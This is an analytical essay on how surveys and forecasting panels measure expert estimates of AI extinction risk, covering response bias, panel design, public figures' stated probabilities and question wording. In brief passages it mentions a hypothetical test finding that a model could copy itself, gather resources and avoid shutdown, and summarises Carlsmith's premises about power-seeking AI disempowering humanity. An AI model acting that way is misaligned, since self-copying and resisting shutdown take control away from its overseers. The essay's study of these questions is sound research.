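Critics of the AI Impacts survey make a more basic objection, that people who worry about AI have more reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future than people who find the subject silly. This objection applies to the level of the estimates as well as the trend. Because 85% of the invited researchers didn't respond in 2023, the data alone can't rule out even extreme values for the share of all invited researchers who would give at least a 10% chance. That share would be about 7%, instead of the 46.5% found among respondents, if every nonrespondent would have given less than 10%. It would be about 92% if every nonrespondent would have given 10% or more.

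Self-selection can have a strong effect. The self-selected audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talk, compared with the researchers' 16.2% in 2023, although the different wording and later date probably explain part of that gap.

The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But such optimism doesn't imply a low risk estimate, since someone who expects very powerful systems may also expect them to be dangerous.

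Responding to critics in the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and mentions that a handful of them wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. She mainly argues that most recipients can't tell that the survey will ask about extinction. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, which gave people with no interest in AI risk a reason to reply. AI Impacts first tested the payment on a small group, who replied at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid group.

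Recognising the organisers or seeing the questions could have affected who answered. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos from Oxford University, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group known for its warnings about AI) and others. The response rate before reminders was 8–9% for every combination, although she notes that this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 were unworried and left in protest, including them would lower the share of respondents with estimates of 10% or more from 46.5% to about 39.5%.

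Some researchers refuse to take part in surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and 12 did so. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI or attention to long-term risks at the expense of current ones. Twelve replies out of thousands of refusals are too few to estimate how many researchers refuse for this reason.

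Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invited author, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Most of these gaps can't have moved the risk figures much. Women were about one in ten of those invited, so their lower response rate changed their share of the sample by roughly three points. Even if their estimates averaged ten points lower than men's, the shortfall would raise the overall mean by only about a third of a point. Respondents in industry and academia had the same median estimate. Researchers with a first degree from an Asian university had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from North America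 and Europe, so missing replies from the Asian-educated group would make the overall estimate too low.

A comparison of this kind can show that the sample has too few women or too few senior researchers, but it can't show whether the more worried people within a group, such as senior men at European universities, were more likely to reply. Grace suggests a better test, which is to offer some people much more than $50 to respond. If the higher payment brought in many more respondents and their average estimate was lower, worried people must have been over-represented among those who responded for the usual payment.

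### People who had thought about the subject

Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have replied out of concern about extinction, and their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample in 2023. Among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", the median was 9%. Grace and colleagues say this difference is hard to interpret, because thinking about the subject may cause worry or result from it.

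The difference looks much larger in another table in their paper, where 71% of people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But a different table in the paper gives both groups a median of 5% on the same question. The two tables can't both be right, because if 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median must be above 10% too. Anyone who wants to use this split should recalculate it from the anonymised answers, which Grace and colleagues have put online.

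A rough calculation that uses neither table supports Grace's conclusion about the level. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", and 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone in the first group gave at least 5%, removing them would leave (57.8 − 10.3)/(100 − 10.3), or about 53%, of the remaining respondents at 5% or more, so the median would still be at least 5%.

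The trend is harder to defend this way, because a sample can have a reliable median of at least 5% in one year and still include more worried people the next. But the very interested group is too small to explain the whole rise by itself. If, in the extreme case, all of its members gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, about 40% of the other respondents must have done the same to produce the overall 46.5% in 2023. To raise the total to 51% with no change of opinion, the very interested group would have to grow from 10.3% of the sample to about 18%. It would have grown only to about 15% if none of its members had stopped replying and the entire fall in the response rate had come from other people. That growth would explain about three of the 4.5 points, and fewer if some very interested people gave low estimates, as some surely did.

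The lower response rate could explain the whole rise only if, among moderately interested researchers, the worried ones were also more likely to keep replying. That is possible, but Grace's evidence makes it less likely than the critics suggest, because a vague invitation with a $50 payment gives worried researchers little more reason to reply than unworried ones.

### Which parts of the decomposition the data allow

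Applying the Kitagawa formula to 2023 and 2024 requires each group's share and mean in both years. Portfolio's summary of the 2024 results has no breakdown by group, and the 2023 paper mostly gives medians.

| Grouping | Published for 2023 | Still needed to split the rise to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of thought | Share who had thought "a great deal"; medians | Group means for 2023; shares and means for 2024 |
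| Region of first degree | Medians | Group means for 2023; shares and means for 2024 |
| Industry or academia | Medians; relative response rates | Group means for 2023; shares and means for 2024 |
| Venue | Share from the original conferences; expected dates | Risk answers by venue for both years, in case the mix within the six venues changed |
| Leading AI companies | Nothing separate | Shares and means for both years |

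The anonymised answers should fill many of the gaps for 2023. Without matching figures for 2024, we can only calculate how large a composition effect would have to be to explain the change, as in the examples above, and judge whether that is plausible.

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in its survey, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, because AI Impacts finds people to survey through the papers they publish there. The gradual disappearance of these researchers from the sample also hides part of any rise in risk estimates if they are more worried than other researchers, or creates a false rise if they are less worried.

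Interviews with company staff don't show which of these is true. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed 22 interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 when SMARTmania described the series. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. But Palisade found people through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that most of those who agreed had something to say and that safety teams are over-represented.

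### Growth of the AI safety community

The AI safety community, as Grace uses the term, consists of people who work mainly on reducing existential risk from AI. It matters for risk estimates because its members answer surveys of AI researchers and because journalists often quote their estimates as expert estimates.

The community has no membership list, so one has to infer its size from sources such as survey invitations. According to AI Impacts' list of risk surveys, Rob Bensinger contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk for a 2021 survey, and another survey went to 135 safety and governance researchers, some at about a dozen organisations and others working independently. These numbers are minimums, because both surveys covered selected organisations. The 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests a rough maximum for people who publish at the main AI venues. In that survey, 10.3%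 of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of advanced AI. If the same share applied to all 18,459 people with working email addresses, about 1,900 had done so, and many of those would not have worked on safety.

By these figures, the community has between the low hundreds and a couple of thousand people, not counting policy staff and others who don't publish in AI venues. The figures don't show how fast it grew, because the lower ones count staff at particular organisations and the upper one counts interested authors.

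Growth could raise or lower stated estimates. Changing careers to work on AI safety is a large step that people who think the risk is 1% seldom take, and those who come to think the danger is small may leave. But people who joined when the field had few jobs and little prestige needed unusually strong convictions, while later recruits may have more moderate views and be attracted by a salary or an interesting technical problem.

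Both effects can occur at once. In an invented example, the surveyed population starts with 50 founders and 950 other researchers. Later, 200 newcomers join the safety community straight from university and begin to publish, and nobody changes their estimate.

| Group | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of the safety community | 50 people, mean 50% | 50 people, mean 50% |
| Newcomers to the safety community | None | 200 people, mean 25% |
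| Other AI researchers | 950 people, mean 14% | 950 people, mean 14% |
| Mean for the safety community | 50% | 30% |
| Mean for all AI researchers | 15.8% | 17.3% |

The newcomers are less worried than the founders but more worried than other researchers, so their arrival lowers the safety community's average by 20 points and raises the average for all researchers by 1.5 points. A journalist would report that experts were becoming less worried if they followed only the safety community, and more worried if they followed the whole field.

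Finding out which effect is stronger in practice would require asking the same kinds of people the same question several times, and the existing surveys don't do this. Bensinger sent his questions directly to the research team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked representatives of five other organisations to pass them on. He received 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%. His questions had no end date and were about the future losing most of its potential value, either because of too little technical safety research or because AI systems pursued something other than what the people deploying them intended.

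In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of prominent figures in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

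These answers are higher than those of AI researchers in general. The 25th-percentile answer at the summit was 14%, while the median AI researcher in the 2024 survey gave 10%, even though that survey's question had no end date, which should if anything raise the estimates. But the summit question didn't mention AI, so respondents could include risks such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One explained that most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% median therefore overstates attendees' estimates of AI risk by an unknown amount.

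The 59 people were also selected in several steps. The organisers invited them, and they chose to attend, answer the survey and agree to publication. Some people in the field objected that the invitations favoured one cluster of organisations and opinions. In such a small group, inviting a few different people could change the result. For example, replacing ten respondents who averaged 34% with ten campaigners for a halt to AI development who averaged 80% would have raised the overall mean to about 42%.

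The 2021 and 2026 surveys differ in the outcome, the horizon, the causes that count and the people asked, so any change between them would be impossible to interpret. Organisers of a future summit could make a better comparison by repeating the 2026 question and recording how long each person has worked in the field. They could then use the Kitagawa formula to separate the effect of newcomers from changes among people who were already in the field.

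### The survey in which 3% named existential risk

Portfolio reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 surveyed AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question, which seems to contradict the high estimates. Portfolio doesn't name the survey, but it is probably the one O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025. Grace writes in her FAQ that their survey was 53% larger than hers, which had 2,778 respondents, so theirs had about 4,250.

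The survey that produced the 3% figure isn't obviously more representative than the AI Impacts survey, though critics could cite its result as evidence that the AI Impacts respondents were mainly people drawn by fear of extinction. Grace, who runs the AI Impacts survey and so has an interest in the comparison, puts the other survey's response rate at 4%, against 15% for hers. She also says that its authors chose whom to survey by a method that isn't transparent and apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. The lower response rate does leave more room for selection.

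The questions differ even more than the samples. An open question about someone's main concern allows only one answer, so a person who thinks extinction is 10% likely can still name something that is already happening. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts chose their top three concerns from a list of 24, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, reached only 26.8%. If people could choose only one of the 24 and spread their choices evenly, each risk would get about 4%.

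The AI Impacts survey shows that the two results are compatible. In 2024, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, and 43% were that concerned about a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe. Yet 51% of those who answered an extinction question put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Many of them might have written "misinformation" if asked for their main concern.

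## Following the same people over time: panels and public figures

Following the same people over time removes all composition effects, including those that splitting respondents into groups misses. If nobody joins or leaves, the change in the average estimate equals the average of the individual changes, so the average can rise only if some people have raised their estimates.

A panel can also detect smaller changes than two separate samples of the same size. AI researchers' answers to the direct extinction question in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 points, so two separate samples of 250 people would give a standard error of 23 × √(2/250), or 2.1 points, for the change in the mean. If the same 250 people answer twice and their two answers have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 23 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)/250), or about 0.65 points, because most of the differences between people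 cancel out. The researchers' mean rose 2.1 points between 2023 and 2024, a change that could easily be chance with separate samples but probably not with such a panel.

Drop-out remains a problem, because a panel measures change only among the people who stay. Suppose 80% of members answer again and their mean estimate rises by two points. The mean for the whole original group would be unchanged only if the missing 20% had lowered their estimates by an average of eight points (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0). If few people drop out, their estimates would have to have fallen implausibly far to cancel the rise.

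Repeated questioning may change answers too. Researchers can check for this by asking a new group, recruited in the same way, the same question in the second round. If the new and returning members give similar answers, the earlier questioning probably had little effect.

However a panel is designed, its members are all exposed to the same news over the same period. A panel can therefore show that people changed their minds, but not whether a test result or the headlines were the reason.

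Even in a panel, the median can mislead readers about how many people changed their estimates. Kestin and Soares found that the median among matched attendees at the Harvard talk rose from 50% to 70%, although most of them had not changed their answers.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments.

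Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately scored highest.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives medians for catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction, defined as the population falling below 5,000.

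| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of debate did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

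Many of the tournament's participants spent far longer on the arguments than a survey respondent does, so hearing the arguments again is unlikely to move people like them much. Newcomers may react differently, as they did at Harvard. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, so it can't show how participants responded to the systems that followed.

When people drop out of a panel, its median can change even if nobody changes their forecast. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median original tournament forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, about 40% lower than the 0.38% median for all 88. For the 21 AI experts who answered, the median was 2%, a third lower than the 3% median for all 29.

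The AI expert group was also small enough for a few people to affect its results a great deal. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, which measured how well they predicted other participants' answers, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, less than a tenth of the median for all 29. High scorers may be better forecasters in general, but predicting other people's answers is a different skill from predicting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later check of the tournament's short-run questions, found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

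People often misquote figures like these. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalls the estimates for AI extinction as 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those were the estimates for extinction from any cause, and the experts' actual estimate for AI extinction was 3%. Anyone who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the experts' estimate had doubled.

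### The structured debate of 2023

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive study, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 participants. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in the field, and the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this work and the concerned participants a median of 31.

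| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

This is a before-and-after comparison of the same people's estimates of the same outcome. The concerned group's median fell by five points while AI risk was prominent in the news, so heavy coverage doesn't always push estimates up. The debate may not have caused even that modest fall, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

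Statisticians would expect some convergence even without the debate. The institute recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a slightly less extreme one the next time, because answers vary from day to day. This effect, called regression to the mean, would lower the concerned group's median and raise the sceptics', which is what happened. A third group with equally extreme views that took no part in the debate would have shown how much of the movement to expect without it.

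The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both saw about a 90% chance that "powerful AI", able to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would exist by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disputes reflected different starting points. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

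When the question covered the next thousand years and added outcomes such as a collapse in population or human well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The 250-fold difference at the start of the project nearly disappears with a broader outcome and a longer period. If a journalist asked both groups about "AI going badly" without giving a date, they might sound almost equally worried.

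The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the strongest was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics thought such a finding was about 1% likely, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

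We can also use these figures to work out what the sceptics' estimate should be if METR doesn't make the finding. Their present estimate must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. So 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%, and *x* is about 0.09%. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if METR made the finding and barely lower it otherwise. Their estimates could therefore stay flat for a long time even if they were willing to change their minds quickly.

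A change of opinion among their own peers was also informative for both groups. Responding to such a change is reasonable if the peers know something, but it means that a few people who change their minds early could lead others to do the same. A panel would correctly record the result as within-person change, although only those first few had responded directly to the evidence. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of the project.

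### The 2026 risk questions

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, or about 82% of the panel, answered that round: 97 think tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people working in industry. That response rate is far higher than the 10–15% in recent AI Impacts surveys, although the institute first had to find people willing to answer questions every month.

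The panel's early waves probably contained no questions about catastrophic risk, since a reply in the comments under *Introducing LEAP* promised some for "future waves". The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel such questions in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. The threshold for a catastrophe was the same as in the 2022 tournament.

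If progress is rapid, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the total risk if progress is slow. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt.

Insider.gr, a Greek news site that carried a version of a Bloomberg article, gives the panel's medians without any assumption about the pace of progress. They are easy to line up with the tournament's:

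| AI catastrophe | AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2022 | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 2% | 0.73% | 0.88% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 5% | 2.13% | 2.4% |

The experts' 2026 figure for this century is less than half their 2022 figure, while the superforecasters' figure has hardly changed, but these figures do not form a trend because the respondents differed, especially the experts. The tournament figures come from 30 AI experts, while LEAP also includes many economists and policy researchers. Even if both expert groups had come from the same population, a sample of 30 would leave a lot of room for chance. With the answers ranked from lowest to highest, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the 10th to the 21st, and on AI risk those answers can be far apart.

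The method also changed. The 2022 participants spent months in discussion and scored points for predicting one another's answers, while LEAP members answer a new survey every month. The two projects use the same 10% threshold, but small differences elsewhere in the questions could also affect the answers, especially for probabilities this low.

The superforecasters' figures for 2030 are the most suggestive of a real change in views. With about four and a half years left instead of eight, someone whose views hadn't changed should usually give a lower number, yet the median rose tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If both questions ran to the end of 2030, the implied annual risk rose about 18-fold. Superforecasters are a small community, so some may have answered both times. But the institute would have to match their answers to show a real change, and people find it hard to distinguish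 between such small probabilities.

The institute has published estimates from the same people before and after a debate, but does not appear to have asked the same people the same AI risk question in different years. The closest it has come is a question about the size of AI's impact, which uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale rates technologies from 1 to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

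In Wave 8 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its 2025 question about where AI will stand on this scale in 2040. Among people who answered both times, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

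A change in membership can't explain these increases, because they come from comparing the same people's answers over time. Specialists revised their views more than the public did in those nine months, as one would expect if they were following the evidence. But specialists also follow AI news more closely, which could also explain the difference.

A greater impact may be good or bad, so the result does not show that panellists' risk estimates rose too. If it means they now think rapid progress is more likely, their overall risk estimates should be higher, because they consider rapid progress more dangerous. Asking the same members the Wave 9 questions again in 2027 would show whether their estimates have changed.

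### Dated records for public figures

Some people have publicly stated their estimates more than once, and each can be treated as a panel of one. A person's estimates are comparable only if the outcome, time horizon and condition stay the same. Recording the reason a person gives for a change also helps, because "I read a new test result" and "I now defer more to my colleagues" call for different interpretations.

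Many of the estimates people quote come from lists. One is *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build superintelligent AI. The table combines dated quotations from that page with some other public statements.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | April 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
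| Joe Carlsmith | May 2022 | Over 10% | Same | By 2070 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | Over 50% | Existential threat from AI | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years, according to press reports |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within ten years of powerful AI |
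| Dan Hendrycks | 2021, as recalled in 2023 | About 20% | "p(doom)" | None |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2023 | Over 80% | "p(doom)" | None |
| Yann LeCun | 2023 and 2024 | No number, but dismisses the risk | AI takeover | None |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates are the clearest record of a rise. He published both figures when he made them, and they refer to the same outcome and end date. He also showed that he reached the first by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. Hadshar lists the first four. Carlsmith thought it 65% likely that AI systems able to plan and act strategically would become feasible, 80% that there would be strong incentives to build them, 40% that it would be much harder to build safe ones than superficially attractive but dangerous ones, and 65% that some would seek power in harmful ways.

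Multiplying the probabilities of these four premises gives about 14%. Carlsmith put the chance that the power-seeking would then disempower humanity at 40%, and the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe at 95%. Multiplying all six gives about 5%.

The calculation shows that small changes to several premises may be enough to double an estimate. If each of the first five premises becomes 15% more likely in relative terms, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes about 75%, the overall estimate doubles to about 10% (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). In the note raising his estimate to over 10%, Carlsmith did not say which premises he had revised, so we can be confident that he changed his mind, but not about why.

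Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reported a much larger rise, but the evidence for it is weaker. In 2023 he said that his estimate had been about 20% two years earlier. People tend to reconstruct their past opinions from their present ones, and someone who feels that he has changed a lot may exaggerate the change. A written estimate from 2021 would show whether he remembered correctly.

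Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training AI models on human feedback, gave two estimates at the same time. He put the chance that most humans die at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in any way within ten years of powerful AI at 46%. The second figure is higher because it covers more outcomes. If a journalist quoted the 20% one year and the 46% the next, Christiano's estimate would seem to have more than doubled.

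Bengio said in 2023 that he had been asking people to convince him not to worry and that nobody had managed it. This suggests that his risk estimate depended partly on not having heard a convincing counterargument, but a single figure isn't enough to tell whether his estimate was rising.

By contrast, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, dismissed fears of an AI takeover in a BBC interview in June 2023 and again in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024, when he argued that existing systems were less intelligent than a cat. He had seen the same advances as Hinton and Bengio, so those advances don't raise everyone's estimate. A table of numerical estimates would leave him out because he gave no percentage.

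### Hinton's wording and the conversion of horizons

Hinton's two figures from 2024 can both be sincere answers to slightly different questions. He has explained that over 50% is his own view, and that he usually gives 10–20% to allow for the opinions of less worried colleagues. A list that used one figure and later switched to the other would show a large change even though his view had not changed.

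The familiar version of Hinton's lower estimate, a 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years, comes from press reports of a BBC radio interview in December 2024. When asked whether he still put the chance at 10%, Hinton said in the quoted answer that his view hadn't really changed and gave the 10–20% range without a time period. The 30 years may therefore come from the reporters or from the context of the interview. Hinton partly agreed when the interviewer remarked that the number was going up, but it would be too strong to say that he doubled his estimate.

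If we accept the 30-year horizon, we can convert the estimate to other horizons. The simplest way is to assume that the risk is the same every year. Then, if the probability over *T* years is *P*, the probability over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(*t*/*T*).

| Estimate | Equivalent per decade | Equivalent over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% over 30 years | 3.5% | 10% |
| 20% over 30 years | 7.2% | 20% |
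| 10% over one decade | 10% | 27.1% |

The last row is less than 30% because humanity can go extinct only once. The chance of surviving all three decades is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, which leaves a 27.1% chance of extinction.

Assuming a constant rate of risk, someone who first says 20% over 30 years and later says 10% over the next decade has raised their estimate by more than a third, from 7.2% to 10% per decade. Without the time horizons, the estimate would appear to have halved.

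A constant rate is often a bad assumption for AI, because most people expect the danger to depend on systems that don't exist yet. The 2022 superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. At a constant rate from October 2022, that would mean about 0.1% by 2100, but their median for 2100 was 2.13%, more than 20 times as high. Converting an estimate from one time horizon to another is safest when the two periods have similar lengths and start at about the same time.

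Christiano's estimates can't be converted in this way without assuming a date for the arrival of powerful AI, because the period they cover starts then. If that date moves closer, the chance of disaster by 2050 rises even though the 20% stays the same. Estimates with no time horizon, such as Bengio's, can't be converted at all.

### Why lists of famous people's estimates overstate trends

The quotations collected by the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website also show an apparent trend. Five people gave a usable single number in 2023. If we use Christiano's figure for most humans dying and treat "over 80%" as 80%, their estimates are 20, 20, 20, 70 and 80%, with a median of 20%. The two people who gave a number in 2024, Hinton and Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque, were both at 50% or more, so the median appears to rise by at least 30 points in a year.

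Nobody appears in both years, so the rise is not evidence that anyone changed their mind. Using Christiano's other figure would raise the 2023 median from 20% to 46% and remove most of the trend. Starting from an earlier date doesn't help, because in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered a question about the chance of human extinction after human-level AI with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Someone compiling a list could find a steep rise since then or none, depending on which number they used.

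Selection also raises the level of the estimates. All the researchers quoted on the page signed the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, so sceptics such as LeCun are not among them. Estimates from a fixed group of worried people could still show a fair trend, but the people on such lists rarely stay the same. People are added when they say something striking, and striking statements about AI risk usually give high estimates.

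The way people update a list can raise its average even if the names stay the same. Suppose ten public figures all start at 30%. Over the next year, three go up to 50%, three go down to 10% and four don't move, so the true average is still 30%. If journalists report only the three increases, the list will contain three estimates of 50% and seven of 30%, and its average will rise to 36% because the decreases weren't reported.

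Some of the estimates also rest on different assumptions about how society will respond. The book's website warns that one person may give a high estimate because they think the world can't prevent a disaster, and another because they think it could but won't. If governments agree on strict limits, the second person's estimate should fall, while the first person's might not. A list that records only "p(doom)" would show the fall but not that it came from a change in politics rather than in the person's view of the technology.

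To make a fairer list, a researcher would choose the people before looking at their latest statements, and record the wording and date of each estimate. They would also search for people who had lowered their estimates or left them unchanged as carefully as for those who had raised them. If someone said nothing new in a given year, the researcher should leave that year blank, because repeating an old figure assumes that the person hasn't changed their mind.

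## Testing for wording, answer format and anchoring on published figures

Surveying the same people each time removes the effect of changing respondents, but their answers also depend on the question's wording, the answer format and the numbers they have already seen. Researchers can measure these influences by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. The groups then differ only by chance, so a gap between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the question.

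### Three versions of one question

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The medians and means below come from that survey.

| Version | Responses | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by "future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
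| Same, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The versions' highest and lowest means are five points apart, more than twice the 2.1-point rise on the no-limit version between 2023 and 2024. Switching versions between surveys could therefore create or hide a change larger than the one AI Impacts found.

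Some of this spread is reasonable, because the 100-year version leaves out later catastrophes and so should get lower answers. Its mean was only 1.8 points lower, which suggests that respondents either expect most of the danger within a century or paid little attention to the period. If all three sets of answers were about equally spread out, the gap is 1.6 standard errors, so it could also be chance.

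Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, yet the mean for the version that named it was 3.2 points higher than for the no-limit version, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors. Naming a mechanism may make the event easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question as assuming that humans lose control, and estimated how likely extinction would be in that case.

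Combining the versions doesn't solve the problem if the share of respondents answering each one changes. In 2022, 149 people answered the no-limit version and 162 the loss-of-control version, and the 100-year version didn't exist yet. If the 2022 respondents had answered each version exactly as people did in 2023, the combined mean would still have fallen from 17.9% to 16.6%, only because the mix of versions had changed.

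Researchers can still measure a trend when wording has a large effect, as long as the wording stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability of high-level machine intelligence, and the other half how probable it would be after a given number of years. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34. That gap is larger than the shift between 2022 and 2023, when the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier. But both surveys used both formats, and even the 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the format can't explain the shift.

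Other changes in wording make no difference, so researchers have to test a change to know whether it matters. When Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to their definition of AI safety research, respondents gave the field the same priority as before.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Answer format can affect estimates as much as wording. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who divided 100% among five outcomes gave the "extremely bad" one a mean of 9%, compared with a mean of 16.2% on the direct question, even though only the five-outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Having to divide the total may have left less room for the worst outcome, although some respondents may also not regard disempowerment as extremely bad.

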